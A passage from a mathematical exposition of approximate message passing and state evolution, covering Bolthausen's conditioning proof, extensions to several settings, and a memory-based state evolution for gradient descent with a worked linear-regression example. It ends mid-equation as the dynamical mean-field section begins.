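\sum_j A_{ij} f(x_{t-1,j}) \approx \sum_j A_{ij} f(\tilde x_j) + f_{t-1,i}\sum_j A_{ij}^2 f'(x_{t-1,j}).
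$$

The numbers $\tilde x_j$ depend only weakly on row $i$ of the matrix, so the sum that contains them is roughly Gaussian. The other sum is close to the average derivative, $b_{t-1,t}$, since the squared matrix entries are each about $1/N$. The update to coordinate $i$ therefore includes a term that depends on the coordinate's own earlier value, and the correction subtracts this term. A training sample's loss derivative returns to that sample in much the same way after one gradient step, multiplied by $\|x_i\|^2\approx 1$.

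Bolthausen (2012), in *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations*, compares the correction to the one in Itô's stochastic calculus, where squares of small random increments also add up to something that does not vanish. The setting is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a magnet, in which $N$ spins with values $\pm1$ interact through random couplings. Each spin affects the others, and their response acts back on it. Bolthausen looked for the average spins $m_i$ with the iteration

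$$
m^{k+1} = \tanh\!\big(h + \beta A m^k - \beta^2(1-\kappa)\, m^{k-1}\big),
\qquad
\kappa = \mathbb E\tanh^2(h+\beta\sqrt{\kappa}\,G),
$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, $h>0$ an external field and $G$ a standard normal variable. This is AMP with $f(x)=\tanh(h+\beta x)$. The average derivative of $f$ is $\beta(1-\kappa)$, which is the coefficient in the iteration once one takes out the common factor $\beta$.

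The starting vector has all coordinates equal to $\sqrt\kappa$, so the mean square of the iterates stays at $\kappa$ and only the covariances between them change. If $\beta^2\,\mathbb E\cosh^{-4}(h+\beta\sqrt\kappa\,G)\le 1$, the covariance between successive iterates rises to $\kappa$ and the iteration converges. Otherwise the covariance approaches a limit below $\kappa$, and the mean squared difference between successive iterates approaches a positive constant. State evolution is correct at each fixed step in both cases, so its validity does not imply that the algorithm converges.

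### The Gaussian conditioning proof

The expansion above ignores many small terms, and a proof has to show that they do not accumulate. Finding the distribution of $f_{t+1}$ given $A$ is hopeless for nonlinear functions, so Bolthausen instead fixed the iterates and found the distribution of $A$ given them.

Suppose the algorithm has produced $x_1,\dots,x_t$. These determine $f_1,\dots,f_{t+1}$ as well. All that the run has revealed about $A$ is the result of $t$ multiplications,

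$$
A f_s = x_s + \sum_{r<s} b_{rs} f_r,\qquad s=1,\dots,t.
$$

With the $f$'s fixed, these equations are linear in the entries of $A$. Let $F$ and $H$ be the matrices with columns $f_1,\dots,f_t$ and $x_1,\dots,x_t$, respectively, and let $B$ be the $t\times t$ matrix with entries $b_{rs}$ for $r<s$ and zeros elsewhere. The equations then become $AF = H + FB$.

A Gaussian vector has a simple distribution given linear equations. It equals a fixed part, which the equations determine, plus an independent copy of the vector projected onto the directions that the equations leave free. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of $f_1,\dots,f_t$, and $P^\perp = I-P$. Given the past, $A$ has the same distribution as

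$$
\big(A - P^\perp A P^\perp\big) + P^\perp \tilde A P^\perp ,
$$

where $\tilde A$ is a new draw of the matrix, independent of everything so far. The part in brackets equals $AP + PAP^\perp$, and one can compute it from $AF$.

Now split the next input into $f_{t+1} = F\alpha + f_\perp$, where $F\alpha$ is a combination of the earlier inputs and $f_\perp$ is orthogonal to all of them. Multiplying by $A$ gives, in distribution,

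$$
A f_{t+1} = \underbrace{H\alpha}_{\text{past iterates}} + \underbrace{FB\alpha + PAf_\perp}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{P^\perp\tilde A f_\perp}_{\text{new noise}} .
$$

The new noise comes from $\tilde A f_\perp$. Since $\tilde A$ is independent of $f_\perp$, the coordinates of $\tilde A f_\perp$ are nearly independent Gaussians with variance $\|f_\perp\|^2/N$. The projection $P^\perp$ removes only $t$ of the $N$ directions, which makes no difference in the limit. The vector $H\alpha$ is a weighted sum of earlier iterates, which are approximately Gaussian by induction.

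Both bias terms are combinations of $f_1,\dots,f_t$. For the second, use the symmetry of $A$ and the fact that $F^{\mathsf T}f_\perp=0$:

$$
PAf_\perp = F(F^{\mathsf T}F)^{-1}(AF)^{\mathsf T}f_\perp = F(F^{\mathsf T}F)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}f_\perp .
$$

So the proof needs the inner products between past iterates and $f_\perp$. Stein's lemma supplies them. For jointly Gaussian variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_t$ with mean zero, it states that

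$$
\mathbb E[Z_r f(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)] = \sum_s \mathbb E[Z_rZ_s]\;\mathbb E[\partial_s f(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)].
$$

Let $\Sigma$ be the $t\times t$ matrix of covariances so far and $b$ the column of new coefficients $b_{1,t+1},\dots,b_{t,t+1}$. By induction, averages over coordinates converge to Gaussian expectations. Therefore $H^{\mathsf T}f_{t+1}/N$ approaches $\Sigma b$, $H^{\mathsf T}F/N$ approaches $\Sigma B$, and $F^{\mathsf T}F/N$ approaches $\Sigma$. Since $f_\perp = f_{t+1}-F\alpha$,

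$$
(F^{\mathsf T}F)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}f_\perp \;\approx\; \Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma b - \Sigma B\alpha) = b - B\alpha .
$$

The total bias is $F\big(B\alpha + b - B\alpha\big) = Fb = \sum_{s\le t} b_{s,t+1}f_s$. This is exactly the Onsager correction, so subtracting it leaves

$$
x_{t+1} \approx H\alpha + \tilde A f_\perp .
$$

The new iterate is Gaussian. Its variance is $\|F\alpha\|^2/N + \|f_\perp\|^2/N = \|f_{t+1}\|^2/N$. Its covariance with $x_s$ is $\langle f_s, F\alpha\rangle/N$, which equals $\langle f_s,f_{t+1}\rangle/N$ because $f_s$ is orthogonal to $f_\perp$. Both match the recursion for $\Sigma$, so the induction continues to the next step.

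In the all-ones example, $F=\mathbf 1$ and $\alpha$ is close to zero, so $f_\perp$ is nearly $x_1$. The bias is then $\mathbf 1\,\|x_1\|^2/N\approx\mathbf 1$, which matches the direct calculation.

The argument depends on $A$ being Gaussian. For other distributions, after conditioning on linear equations in $A$, the part of $A$ they leave undetermined cannot be replaced by that of an independent copy, and proofs for non-Gaussian matrices, such as Han's, use other methods.

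### The convergence theorem

Let each $f_t$ apply the same Lipschitz function to every coordinate. For a fixed number of steps $t$ and any pseudo-Lipschitz test function $\psi$,

$$
\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \psi(x_{1,i},\dots,x_{t,i}) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb E\,\psi(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)\qquad\text{as } N\to\infty,
$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_t$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma_{st}$. The histogram of the coordinates of $x_t$ thus approaches a normal curve with variance $\Sigma_{tt}$, and taking $\psi$ to be a product gives the inner product between two iterates. Bayati and Montanari proved convergence with probability one for functions of the latest iterate. They also allowed test functions that grow faster than quadratically, provided that the starting vector has enough bounded moments. The theorem gives no rate of convergence in $N$.

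They explain the result by comparing AMP with a hypothetical algorithm that draws a new matrix at every step and has no correction term. Given the past, its next iterate is exactly Gaussian with variance close to $\|f_t\|^2/N$. If $f_t$ uses only the latest iterate, the algorithm has the same variances $\Sigma_{tt}$ as AMP on a single matrix. The joint distributions differ because its iterates are uncorrelated across steps, while AMP iterates have covariances $\Sigma_{st}$.

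A practical implementation can estimate the correction coefficients from its own iterates. Berthier, Montanari and Nguyen (2017) proved in *State Evolution for Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions* that the theorem still holds with any estimates that converge to the right values. When $f_t$ depends only on $x_{t-1}$, one choice is the average of its derivative over the coordinates of $x_{t-1}$. Another is the ratio $\langle x_{t-1},f_t\rangle/\|x_{t-1}\|^2$, which follows from Stein's lemma and needs no derivatives.

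### Rectangular matrices and linear regression

For an $n\times d$ data matrix $X$ with Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, AMP alternates between the sample side and the feature side:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u^t &= X\,G_t(v^t) - b_t\,F_{t-1}(u^{t-1}), & b_t &= \mathbb E[G_t'(V^t)],\\
v^{t+1} &= X^{\mathsf T}F_t(u^t) - c_t\,G_t(v^t), & c_t &= \delta\,\mathbb E[F_t'(U^t)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The iteration starts from a vector $G_1$ independent of $X$, with $F_0=0$. The Gaussian variables $U^t$ and $V^t$ describe a typical coordinate on each side. $U^t$ has variance $\mathbb E[G_t(V^t)^2]$, and $V^{t+1}$ has variance $\delta\,\mathbb E[F_t(U^t)^2]$. The factor $\delta$ appears because multiplying by $X^{\mathsf T}$ sums $n=\delta d$ terms, while the entries of $X$ have variance $1/d$. Javanmard and Montanari (2012), in *State Evolution for General Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, derived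 the rectangular case from the symmetric one by letting the functions differ between blocks of coordinates. Their results also cover Gaussian matrices whose entry variances differ between blocks.

The original use of AMP was linear regression, $y = X\theta_*+\varepsilon$ with noise variance $\varsigma^2$. Starting from $\hat\theta^0=0$, the algorithm computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
r^t &= y - X\hat\theta^t + \frac1\delta\,\langle S_{t-1}'\rangle\, r^{t-1},\\
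\hat\theta^{t+1} &= S_t\Big(\hat\theta^t + \frac1\delta X^{\mathsf T}r^t\Big),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $S_t$ acts on each coordinate and $\langle S_{t-1}'\rangle$ is the average of its derivative at the previous step. For sparse vectors, a common choice of $S_t$ is the proximal map for the penalty $|x|$, which sets small coordinates to zero. Without the term in $r^{t-1}$, the algorithm is then proximal gradient descent with $\eta=1$, because the gradient step for the squared loss adds $\frac{\eta}{\delta}X^{\mathsf T}r^t$ to the weights.

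With that term, the input to $S_t$ behaves like the true coefficients plus independent Gaussian noise. If $\Theta$ has the distribution of the coordinates of $\theta_*$ and $G$ is standard normal, a typical coordinate of the input is distributed as $\Theta+\tau_tG$, with

$$
\tau_0^2 = \frac{\varsigma^2+\mathbb E[\Theta^2]}{\delta},\qquad
\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac1\delta\Big(\varsigma^2 + \mathbb E\big[(S_t(\Theta+\tau_tG)-\Theta)^2\big]\Big).
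$$

AMP thus turns regression into a sequence of simpler problems, each of which is to estimate a number from a noisy copy. The best $S_t$ is the conditional expectation of $\Theta$ given $\Theta+\tau_tG$, which gives the linear-regression recursion behind the lower bound of Celentano and colleagues. Bayati and Montanari cite simulations in which the version without the correction behaved very differently and did not follow state evolution, even in high dimension.

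They also checked the recursion against an independent result. If $\Theta$ is Gaussian, the best $S_t$ is linear and one can solve for the limiting error. It equals the error of the optimal linear estimator, which information theorists calculated in 1999 from the eigenvalues of random matrices. With two samples per feature, $\varsigma^2=1/4$ and $\mathbb E[\Theta^2]=1$, both errors are 0.175.

### Iterates with several columns

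A network with $q$ neurons needs iterates with $q$ columns. Javanmard and Montanari proved state evolution for this case, with $q$ fixed as the dimension grows and functions that act on one row at a time. In the symmetric form, $x_t$ and $f_t$ are now $N\times q$ matrices, and the numbers in the recursion become $q\times q$ matrices:

$$
x_t = Af_t - \sum_{s<t} f_s J_{st}^{\mathsf T},\qquad
J_{st} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f_{t,i}}{\partial z_{s,i}}\right],\qquad
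\Sigma_{st} = \frac1N\,\mathbb E\big[f_s^{\mathsf T}f_t\big].
$$

Here $f_{t,i}$ and $z_{s,i}$ are rows, so each derivative is a $q\times q$ Jacobian matrix. In the last formula, $f_s$ and $f_t$ are evaluated at the Gaussian process. A typical row of $x_t$ is a $q$-dimensional Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma_{tt}$.

The off-diagonal entries of $J_{st}$ matter because the same matrix $A$ multiplies all the columns. If column $j$ of $f_t$ depends on column $k$ of an earlier iterate, column $j$ of $Af_t$ contains a bias from column $k$. This happens in a two-layer network, where the loss derivative for each neuron depends on the preactivations of all the neurons. Correcting each neuron separately would remove only part of the bias.

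### Functions that mix coordinates

Berthier and colleagues extended state evolution to non-separable functions, in which one output coordinate can depend on many input coordinates. An image denoiser, for example, computes each pixel from its surroundings. The formula for $\Sigma_{st}$ stays the same, and $b_{st}$ is still the sum of the diagonal derivatives divided by $N$, although each derivative may now depend on the whole vector. The functions must be Lipschitz with a constant that does not grow with $N$, and the normalized inner products in the recursion must have limits. The test function may also mix coordinates if it satisfies a pseudo-Lipschitz bound in which every vector's length is divided by $\sqrt N$.

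The conditioning proof inverts $F^{\mathsf T}F$, which is impossible if $f_1,\dots,f_t$ are linearly dependent. For separable functions this happens only in trivial cases, but non-separable functions could all map into the same low-dimensional subspace. To avoid this, Berthier and colleagues add a small random vector $\varepsilon\xi_t$ to each $f_t$, which makes the inputs linearly independent with probability one. They then show that both the algorithm and its state evolution change continuously with $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero.

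The proof also simplifies the induction with an auxiliary algorithm called Long AMP. Its next iterate is $H\alpha + P^\perp A f_\perp$, which has no bias to cancel. Long AMP is less convenient to run than AMP because each step uses all the earlier iterates, but its distribution given the past is easier to handle. The proof establishes state evolution for Long AMP and then shows that the distance between its iterates and those of AMP, divided by $\sqrt N$, goes to zero.

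In one simulation, Berthier and colleagues recovered a $170\times170$ matrix of rank 17 from random linear measurements, with 0.65 measurements per entry. The nonlinear function shrank the singular values of the current estimate, so each entry of the output depended on the entire matrix. State evolution predicted the error at each iteration very accurately. It also closely tracked the recovery of a $170\times170$ image from half as many noisy measurements as pixels, using a denoiser that averages similar patches. The derivatives of this denoiser were hard to calculate, so the researchers estimated the correction by adding a small random perturbation to the input and measuring the change in the output.

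These results for non-separable functions assume a Gaussian matrix. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) shows that they can fail when the entries have other distributions, unless the functions satisfy further conditions.

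## From message passing to gradient descent: state evolution with memory

Gradient descent lacks the Onsager correction that AMP uses to subtract bias from its iterates, so the convergence theorem for AMP does not apply to it directly. But the bias left in its iterates is a combination of vectors that the algorithm has already computed, and state evolution predicts the coefficients. One can therefore subtract the bias in the analysis, apply the AMP theorem to what remains, and add the bias back. This gives a state evolution for gradient descent in which each step depends on all the earlier ones.

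### The change of variables

Take a GFOM in the symmetric form

$$
x_t = A f_t(x_{<t}) + g_t(x_{<t}),
$$

where $A$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix and $f_1$ and $g_1$ are fixed vectors. The aim is to find an AMP algorithm, with iterates $a_1, a_2, \dots$, from which one can compute every $x_t$ without using $A$ again.

AMP has nothing to correct at the first step, so $a_1 = Af_1$ and

$$
x_1 = a_1 + g_1 .
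$$

At the second step, the GFOM multiplies $A$ by $f_2(x_1)$. In terms of $a_1$, this vector is $\hat f_2(a_1) = f_2(a_1+g_1)$. An AMP algorithm that uses the function $\hat f_2$ computes

$$
a_2 = A\hat f_2(a_1) - b_{12} f_1,
$$

where $b_{12}$ is the Onsager coefficient for $\hat f_2$. Solving for $A\hat f_2(a_1)$ and substituting it into the GFOM update gives

$$
x_2 = a_2 + b_{12} f_1 + g_2(a_1+g_1).
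$$

The matrix has disappeared from the right-hand side. The same substitution works at every later step. Write $\varphi_t$ for the function that recovers $x_t$ from $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Then

$$
\hat f_t = f_t(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{t-1}),\qquad
\varphi_t = a_t + \sum_{s<t} b_{st}\hat f_s + g_t(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{t-1}).
$$

Celentano and colleagues gave the rectangular version of this construction in their 2020 paper on estimation error. They observed that the algebra works for any fixed numbers $b_{st}$. Changing them alters $a_t$ and $\varphi_t$ together but leaves $x_t$ unchanged. The Onsager coefficients are special because they make the $a_t$ approximately Gaussian.

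If the original functions are Lipschitz, so are the $\varphi_t$, because sums and compositions of Lipschitz functions are Lipschitz. The AMP theorem then applies, so averages over the coordinates of $x_t$ converge to the corresponding expectations for $\varphi_t(z_1,\dots,z_t)$, where $z_s$ is the Gaussian vector that state evolution assigns to $a_s$. The AMP algorithm is used only in the proof.

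Power iteration on the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$ is a quick check. Here $g_t=0$ and $f_t$ returns the latest iterate, so $x_1=a_1$ and $x_2=a_2+\mathbf 1$. The third AMP function is then $\hat f_3=a_2+\mathbf 1$, so $x_3=a_3+a_1$. By state evolution, $a_3$ has variance $\mathbb E[(Z_2+1)^2]=2$, where $Z_2$ is standard normal. The variance of $a_1$ is 1, and so is its covariance with $a_3$. A coordinate of $x_3=A^3\mathbf 1$ therefore has variance $2+1+2\cdot 1=5$, which matches the value computed from the eigenvalues of $A$.

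For a rectangular data matrix, the substitution alternates between samples and features. The labels depend on $X\theta_*$, so multiplying a function of them by $X^{\mathsf T}$ adds a multiple of $\theta_*$ to the noise. The feature-side AMP iterates therefore behave like $\alpha_t\theta_*$ plus Gaussian noise, where the number $\alpha_t$ also comes from state evolution.

In a 2021 paper, Celentano and colleagues applied the change of variables to gradient flow by first dividing time into small steps.

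### A recursion without the detour

The change of variables proves that a state evolution exists, but it is awkward to use. One has to build the functions $\hat f_t$, work out the AMP recursion for them, and then translate the answer back. Reeves removed the detour with a recursion that goes directly from $f_t$ and $g_t$ to the limiting process. It compares the iterates $x_t$ with vectors

$$
\bar x_t = m_t(\bar x_{<t}) + z_t ,
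$$

where $m_t$ is a deterministic function of the past, called the drift here. The vectors $z_1,z_2,\dots$ are Gaussian with covariances $\Sigma_{st}$, as in state evolution for AMP. The recursion starts with $m_1=g_1$ and $\Sigma_{11}=\|f_1\|^2/N$ and continues with

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= g_t + \sum_{s<t} b_{st}\, f_s,\\
b_{st} &= \frac1N\sum_{r<t}\big(\Sigma_{<t}^{+}\big)_{sr}\;\mathbb E\big\langle z_r,\, f_t(\bar x_{<t})\big\rangle,\\
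\Sigma_{st} &= \frac1N\,\mathbb E\big\langle f_s(\bar x_{<s}),\, f_t(\bar x_{<t})\big\rangle .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Sigma_{<t}$ is the covariance matrix of the first $t-1$ steps, and $\Sigma_{<t}^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The first line adds the bias back to the algorithm's own term $g_t$. The last line is the AMP formula for the covariance, except that the functions now act on a process with drift.

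The coefficients $b_{1t},\dots,b_{t-1,t}$ are the least-squares weights for approximating $f_t(\bar x_{<t})$ by a weighted sum of the past noise vectors $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$. Computing them requires only expected products, so the functions need finite second moments but don't have to be differentiable.

The sign function shows the difference. Suppose $f_2(x)$ is $+1$ for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$, and $\bar x_1=z_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging it over the coordinates would give $b_{12}=0$. The regression formula gives

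$$
b_{12}=\frac{\mathbb E|Z|}{\sigma^2}=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma},
$$

where $Z$ is one coordinate of $z_1$. One can write down the recursion for such a function, although the error bounds that Reeves proves for the iterates require Lipschitz functions.

When the derivatives do exist, Stein's lemma turns the regression coefficients into average derivatives:

$$
b_{st}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E\left[\frac{d f_{t,i}}{d z_{s,i}}\right].
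$$

These are total derivatives. A change in $z_s$ changes $\bar x_s$, which changes the drift at later steps and so affects $f_t$ in several ways. Reeves writes the direct and indirect effects as separate terms.

AMP is the special case with $g_t=-\sum_{s<t}b_{st}f_s$. This choice makes the drift zero, so only the direct effect remains and $\bar x_t=z_t$ is Gaussian. According to *Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices*, this simplicity is so useful that many researchers have tried to design algorithms that have it. Gradient descent has a nonzero drift.

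### The process for gradient descent

Consider a single neuron and a loss $\ell(r,y)$, with $\ell'$ its derivative in the preactivation $r$. For gradient descent, the limiting process has two parts. $\Theta^t$ stands for a typical weight and $R^t$ for the preactivation of a typical training sample. The label is $Y=\varphi(w^*)+\varepsilon$, where $\varphi$ is again the link function and $w^*$ stands for the projection on $\theta_*$. Let $D^t=\ell'(R^t,Y)$. From here on, $w^t$ and $u^t$ denote Gaussian noise on the sample side and the feature side. Dandi and colleagues give equations for general first-order methods with a rectangular $X$. For gradient descent, with entries of variance $1/d$, they become

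$$
\begin{aligned}
R^t &= w^t + \frac1\delta\sum_{s<t}\mathbb E\left[\frac{d\Theta^t}{du^s}\right] D^s,\\
\Theta^{t+1} &= \Theta^t - \eta\left(u^t + \mathbb E\left[\frac{dD^t}{dw^*}\right]\Theta_* + \sum_{s\le t}\mathbb E\left[\frac{dD^t}{dw^s}\right]\Theta^s\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

The noise has mean zero and covariances

$$
\mathbb E[w^sw^t]=\mathbb E[\Theta^s\Theta^t],\qquad
\mathbb E[w^*w^t]=\mathbb E[\Theta_*\Theta^t],\qquad
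\mathbb E[u^su^t]=\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E[D^sD^t],
$$

and $w^*$ has variance $\mathbb E[\Theta_*^2]$. The noise $u^t$ is independent of $\Theta^0$ and $\Theta_*$.

One can solve the equations in the order the algorithm runs. The distribution of $\Theta^0$ and $\Theta_*$ fixes that of $w^0$ and $w^*$. This gives $D^0$, its average derivatives and the variance of $u^0$, which determine $\Theta^1$. The distribution of $\Theta^1$ then fixes $w^1$ and the first memory coefficient, and so on. For a network with $q$ neurons and fixed output weights, $\Theta^t$ and $R^t$ have $q$ coordinates and each average derivative is a $q\times q$ matrix. The calculation grows with $q$ and the number of steps but does not depend on $n$ or $d$.

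The sum in the first equation generalizes the term $-(\eta/\delta)\ell_i$ by which one gradient step changes a sample's own preactivation. Since $\Theta^1$ contains $-\eta u^0$, the coefficient of $D^0$ in $R^1$ is $-\eta/\delta$.

Physicists derive such equations with the dynamical cavity method, which isolates one coordinate and calculates how the rest of the system responds to it. Suppose we train the network without sample $i$. The sample's preactivations in this run, which correspond to $w^t$, are Gaussian because the weights don't depend on the sample. When we put the sample back, it affects its own later preactivations, adding a multiple of $D^s$ for each earlier step $s$. Second-order effects vanish as $d$ grows.

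Dandi and colleagues turned this argument into a proof for any fixed number of steps, assuming Lipschitz functions and independent sub-Gaussian entries. The proof treats AMP and gradient descent the same way. The first-order reaction cancels in AMP, leaving only the Gaussian term, but remains in gradient descent as a memory term.

As $\delta\to\infty$, the memory in $R^t$ and the noise $u^t$ both vanish. The derivatives of $D^t$ with respect to earlier $w^s$ vanish too, because $D^t$ depends on them only through the memory. What remains is a step of population gradient descent,

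$$
\Theta^{t+1}=\Theta^t-\eta\left(\mathbb E\left[\frac{dD^t}{dw^*}\right]\Theta_*+\mathbb E\left[\frac{dD^t}{dw^t}\right]\Theta^t\right).
$$

The nonlinear function $\ell'$ acts only on the sample side. The equation for $\Theta^{t+1}$ is linear, so a weight after $t$ steps is a weighted sum of its initial value, the hidden coordinate $\Theta_*$ and the noise $u^0,\dots,u^{t-1}$. Given its initial value and $\Theta_*$, the weight is normally distributed, even when the loss is not convex. Han proved a version of this for each coordinate in linear models with a general smooth loss, starting from zero. In that case, the error of a weight is approximately normal, with a mean proportional to the true coefficient. The result allows an $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps the update linear, but Han points out that other convex penalties do not allow such a simple description.

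### Linear regression, step by step

Noiseless linear regression is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $y=X\theta_*$ with $\delta=2$, and let the coordinates of $\theta_*$ have mean square 1. Gradient descent starts from $\theta^0=0$ and computes

$$
\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\frac{\eta}{\delta}X^{\mathsf T}(y-X\theta^t),\qquad \eta=0.5 .
$$

It is convenient to follow the signal error $e^t=\theta_*-\theta^t$ and the residual $r^t=y-X\theta^t=Xe^t$. They satisfy

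$$
r^t=Xe^t,\qquad e^{t+1}=e^t-0.25\,X^{\mathsf T}r^t,\qquad e^0=\theta_* .
$$

This is again a GFOM, with $e^t$ and $r^t$ in place of the weights and preactivations. The test error is the mean square of the coordinates of $e^t$, because a new input has independent entries of variance $1/d$. The training error is the mean square of the coordinates of $r^t$. Both errors are 1 at the start.

For the first step, write coordinate $i$ of $X^{\mathsf T}r^0=X^{\mathsf T}Xe^0$ as

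$$
\sum_{k=1}^n X_{ki}^2\,e_i^0+\sum_{k=1}^n X_{ki}\sum_{j\ne i}X_{kj}\,e_j^0 .
$$

The first sum is close to $2e_i^0$, because it adds $n=2d$ squares with mean $1/d$. The second is approximately Gaussian with variance 2. Dividing by $\delta=2$ gives $\tfrac12X^{\mathsf T}r^0\approx e^0+u^0$, where $u^0$ has variance 0.5. Since $0.25\,X^{\mathsf T}r^0$ is half of this,

$$
e^1=0.5\,e^0-0.5\,u^0 .
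$$

The test error after one step is $0.25+0.25\times0.5=0.375$. (These equations describe the limit, so the equals sign refers to the distribution of a typical coordinate.)

The new residual has the same form as a neuron's preactivation after one step. It is a Gaussian part $w^1$ plus the sample's own contribution, which has coefficient $-\eta/\delta=-0.25$:

$$
r^1=w^1-0.25\,r^0 .
$$

The noise variables $w^0=r^0$ and $w^1$ have the same second moments as $e^0$ and $e^1$. Their variances are 1 and 0.375, and their covariance is $\mathbb E[e^0e^1]=0.5$. The training error is therefore

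$$
\mathbb E[(r^1)^2]=0.375-2(0.25)(0.5)+(0.25)^2=0.1875,
$$

which is half the test error.

For the second step, write the residual as $r^1=w^1-0.25\,w^0$. Its derivative is 1 with respect to $w^1$ and $-0.25$ with respect to $w^0$, so the general recursion gives

$$
\tfrac12X^{\mathsf T}r^1\approx e^1-0.25\,e^0+u^1 .
$$

Subtracting half of this from $e^1$ leaves

$$
\begin{aligned}
e^2&=0.5\,e^1+0.125\,e^0-0.5\,u^1\\
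&=0.375\,e^0-0.25\,u^0-0.5\,u^1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The covariances of $u^0$ and $u^1$ are half those of the residuals. Since $\mathbb E[r^0r^1]=0.5-0.25=0.25$, the covariance of $u^0$ and $u^1$ is 0.125. The variance of $u^1$ is $0.1875/2=0.09375$. The test error after two steps is then

$$
0.375^2+0.25^2(0.5)+0.5^2(0.09375)+2(0.25)(0.5)(0.125)=0.2266 .
$$

In terms of the weights, $\theta^2$ is 0.625 times the true signal plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.086.

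Because the algorithm is linear, the eigenvalues of $S=X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$ provide an independent check. The signal error is $e^t=(I-0.5S)^te^0$. In high dimension, the eigenvalues of $S$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the standard limit for matrices of this kind. At $\delta=2$ the averages of $\lambda,\lambda^2,\lambda^3,\lambda^4$ over the eigenvalues are 1, 1.5, 2.75 and 5.625. Expanding $(1-0.5\lambda)^2$ and $(1-0.5\lambda)^4$ gives the two test errors,

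$$
\begin{aligned}
1-1+0.25(1.5)&=0.375,\\
1-2+1.5(1.5)-0.5(2.75)+0.0625(5.625)&=0.2266 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The training error after one step is the average of $\lambda(1-0.5\lambda)^2$, which is $1-1.5+0.25(2.75)=0.1875$. All three values agree with state evolution. Eigenvalues alone would not be enough for a nonlinear neuron, but the recursion would work the same way.

### What reusing the data changes

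Two other procedures help to interpret these numbers. Population gradient descent, which has unlimited data, multiplies the signal error by $1-\eta=0.5$ at each step. At each step, gradient descent with fresh data draws a new $X$ with $n$ rows and multiplies the test error by $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/\delta=0.375$, so it uses twice as many samples over two steps.

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps |
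|---|---|---|---|
| Population gradient descent, test error | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Fresh data at each step, test error | 1 | 0.375 | 0.1406 |
| Same data at each step, test error | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2266 |
| Same data at each step, training error | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0820 |

The first step is identical with fresh and reused data, since the starting point does not depend on $X$. After the second step, the test error is 0.086 higher with reused data. Most of this increase comes from the effect of an earlier iterate on the second gradient. Apart from noise, that gradient points along $e^1$ with fresh data but along $e^1-0.25\,e^0$ with reused data, so the step removes less of the original error. The coefficient of $e^0$ in $e^2$ is then 0.375 instead of 0.25, which raises the test error by $0.375^2-0.25^2=0.078$.

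The spread of the eigenvalues makes the second gradient weaker. They lie between about 0.09 and 2.91, and each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1-0.5\lambda$, so a step removes only about 4% of the error where $\lambda$ is smallest. After one step, a larger share of the remaining error lies in directions in which the training inputs vary little. The next step uses the same inputs, which again provide little information about those directions. A new dataset would have different directions of low variance.

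Extra noise accounts for the remaining 0.008. Sampling noise is independent from step to step with fresh data, but with reused data $u^0$ and $u^1$ have a positive covariance. The two steps therefore tend to push a weight in the same wrong direction, which adds 0.031 to the test error. Most of this increase is offset because residuals are smaller on data the algorithm has already fitted than on new data. The variance of $u^1$ is 0.094 instead of 0.188, which lowers the test error by 0.023.

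Reusing the data also makes the training error lower than the test error. It is half the test error after one step and about 36% of it after two. In this example, the ratio of training to test error is the average eigenvalue of $S$, with each direction weighted by its remaining squared error. The ratio starts at 1 and falls as gradient descent fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

*Decoupled Descent* (Lovig, 2026) uses nearly the same example to show that the training error of gradient descent stops tracking the test error when $n$ and $d$ are comparable. In that version, the labels are all zero and the starting point is nonzero, so the weights themselves play the role of $e^t$. We can also use the memory term to correct the training error. Adding $0.25\,r^0$ back to the training residual $r^1$ gives $w^1$, whose mean square is 0.375, exactly the test error. Lovig builds corrections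 of this kind into the training algorithm, which changes the path of the weights as well as the measured error.

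## Gradient flow and the dynamical mean-field equations

When the step size of gradient descent goes to zero, the sums over past steps in state evolution become integrals. The resulting system of equations for a random function of time is called dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). Physicists derived the first such equations in the early 1980s, and mathematicians later proved them for a few models of magnets with random interactions. Celentano and colleagues proved them in 2021 for gradient flow on a random dataset. The statements below follow the April 2026 revision of their paper.

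### The flow

Let $t$ now be the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, so that time is a real number. One gradient step on the two-layer network adds $-\frac{\eta}{\delta}X^{\mathsf T}D(XW;y)$ to the weights. Dividing by $\eta$ and letting it go to zero gives gradient flow. The theorem covers a larger class of flows,

$$
\frac{dW^t}{dt} = -W^t\Lambda^t - \frac1\delta X^{\mathsf T}\ell_t(XW^t;z).
$$

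The function $\ell_t$ maps the $q$ preactivations of one sample to $q$ numbers. It may change with time and need not be the gradient of any loss. The symmetric $q\times q$ matrix $\Lambda^t$ allows for weight decay. The vector $z$ is independent of $X$ and holds one noise variable per sample.

### The limiting system

Write $\theta^t$ for a typical row of $W^t$ and $r^t$ for a typical row of $XW^t$. These are the continuous-time versions of $\Theta^t$ and $R^t$, and the letter $R$ now stands for response functions. The two processes satisfy

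$$
\begin{aligned}
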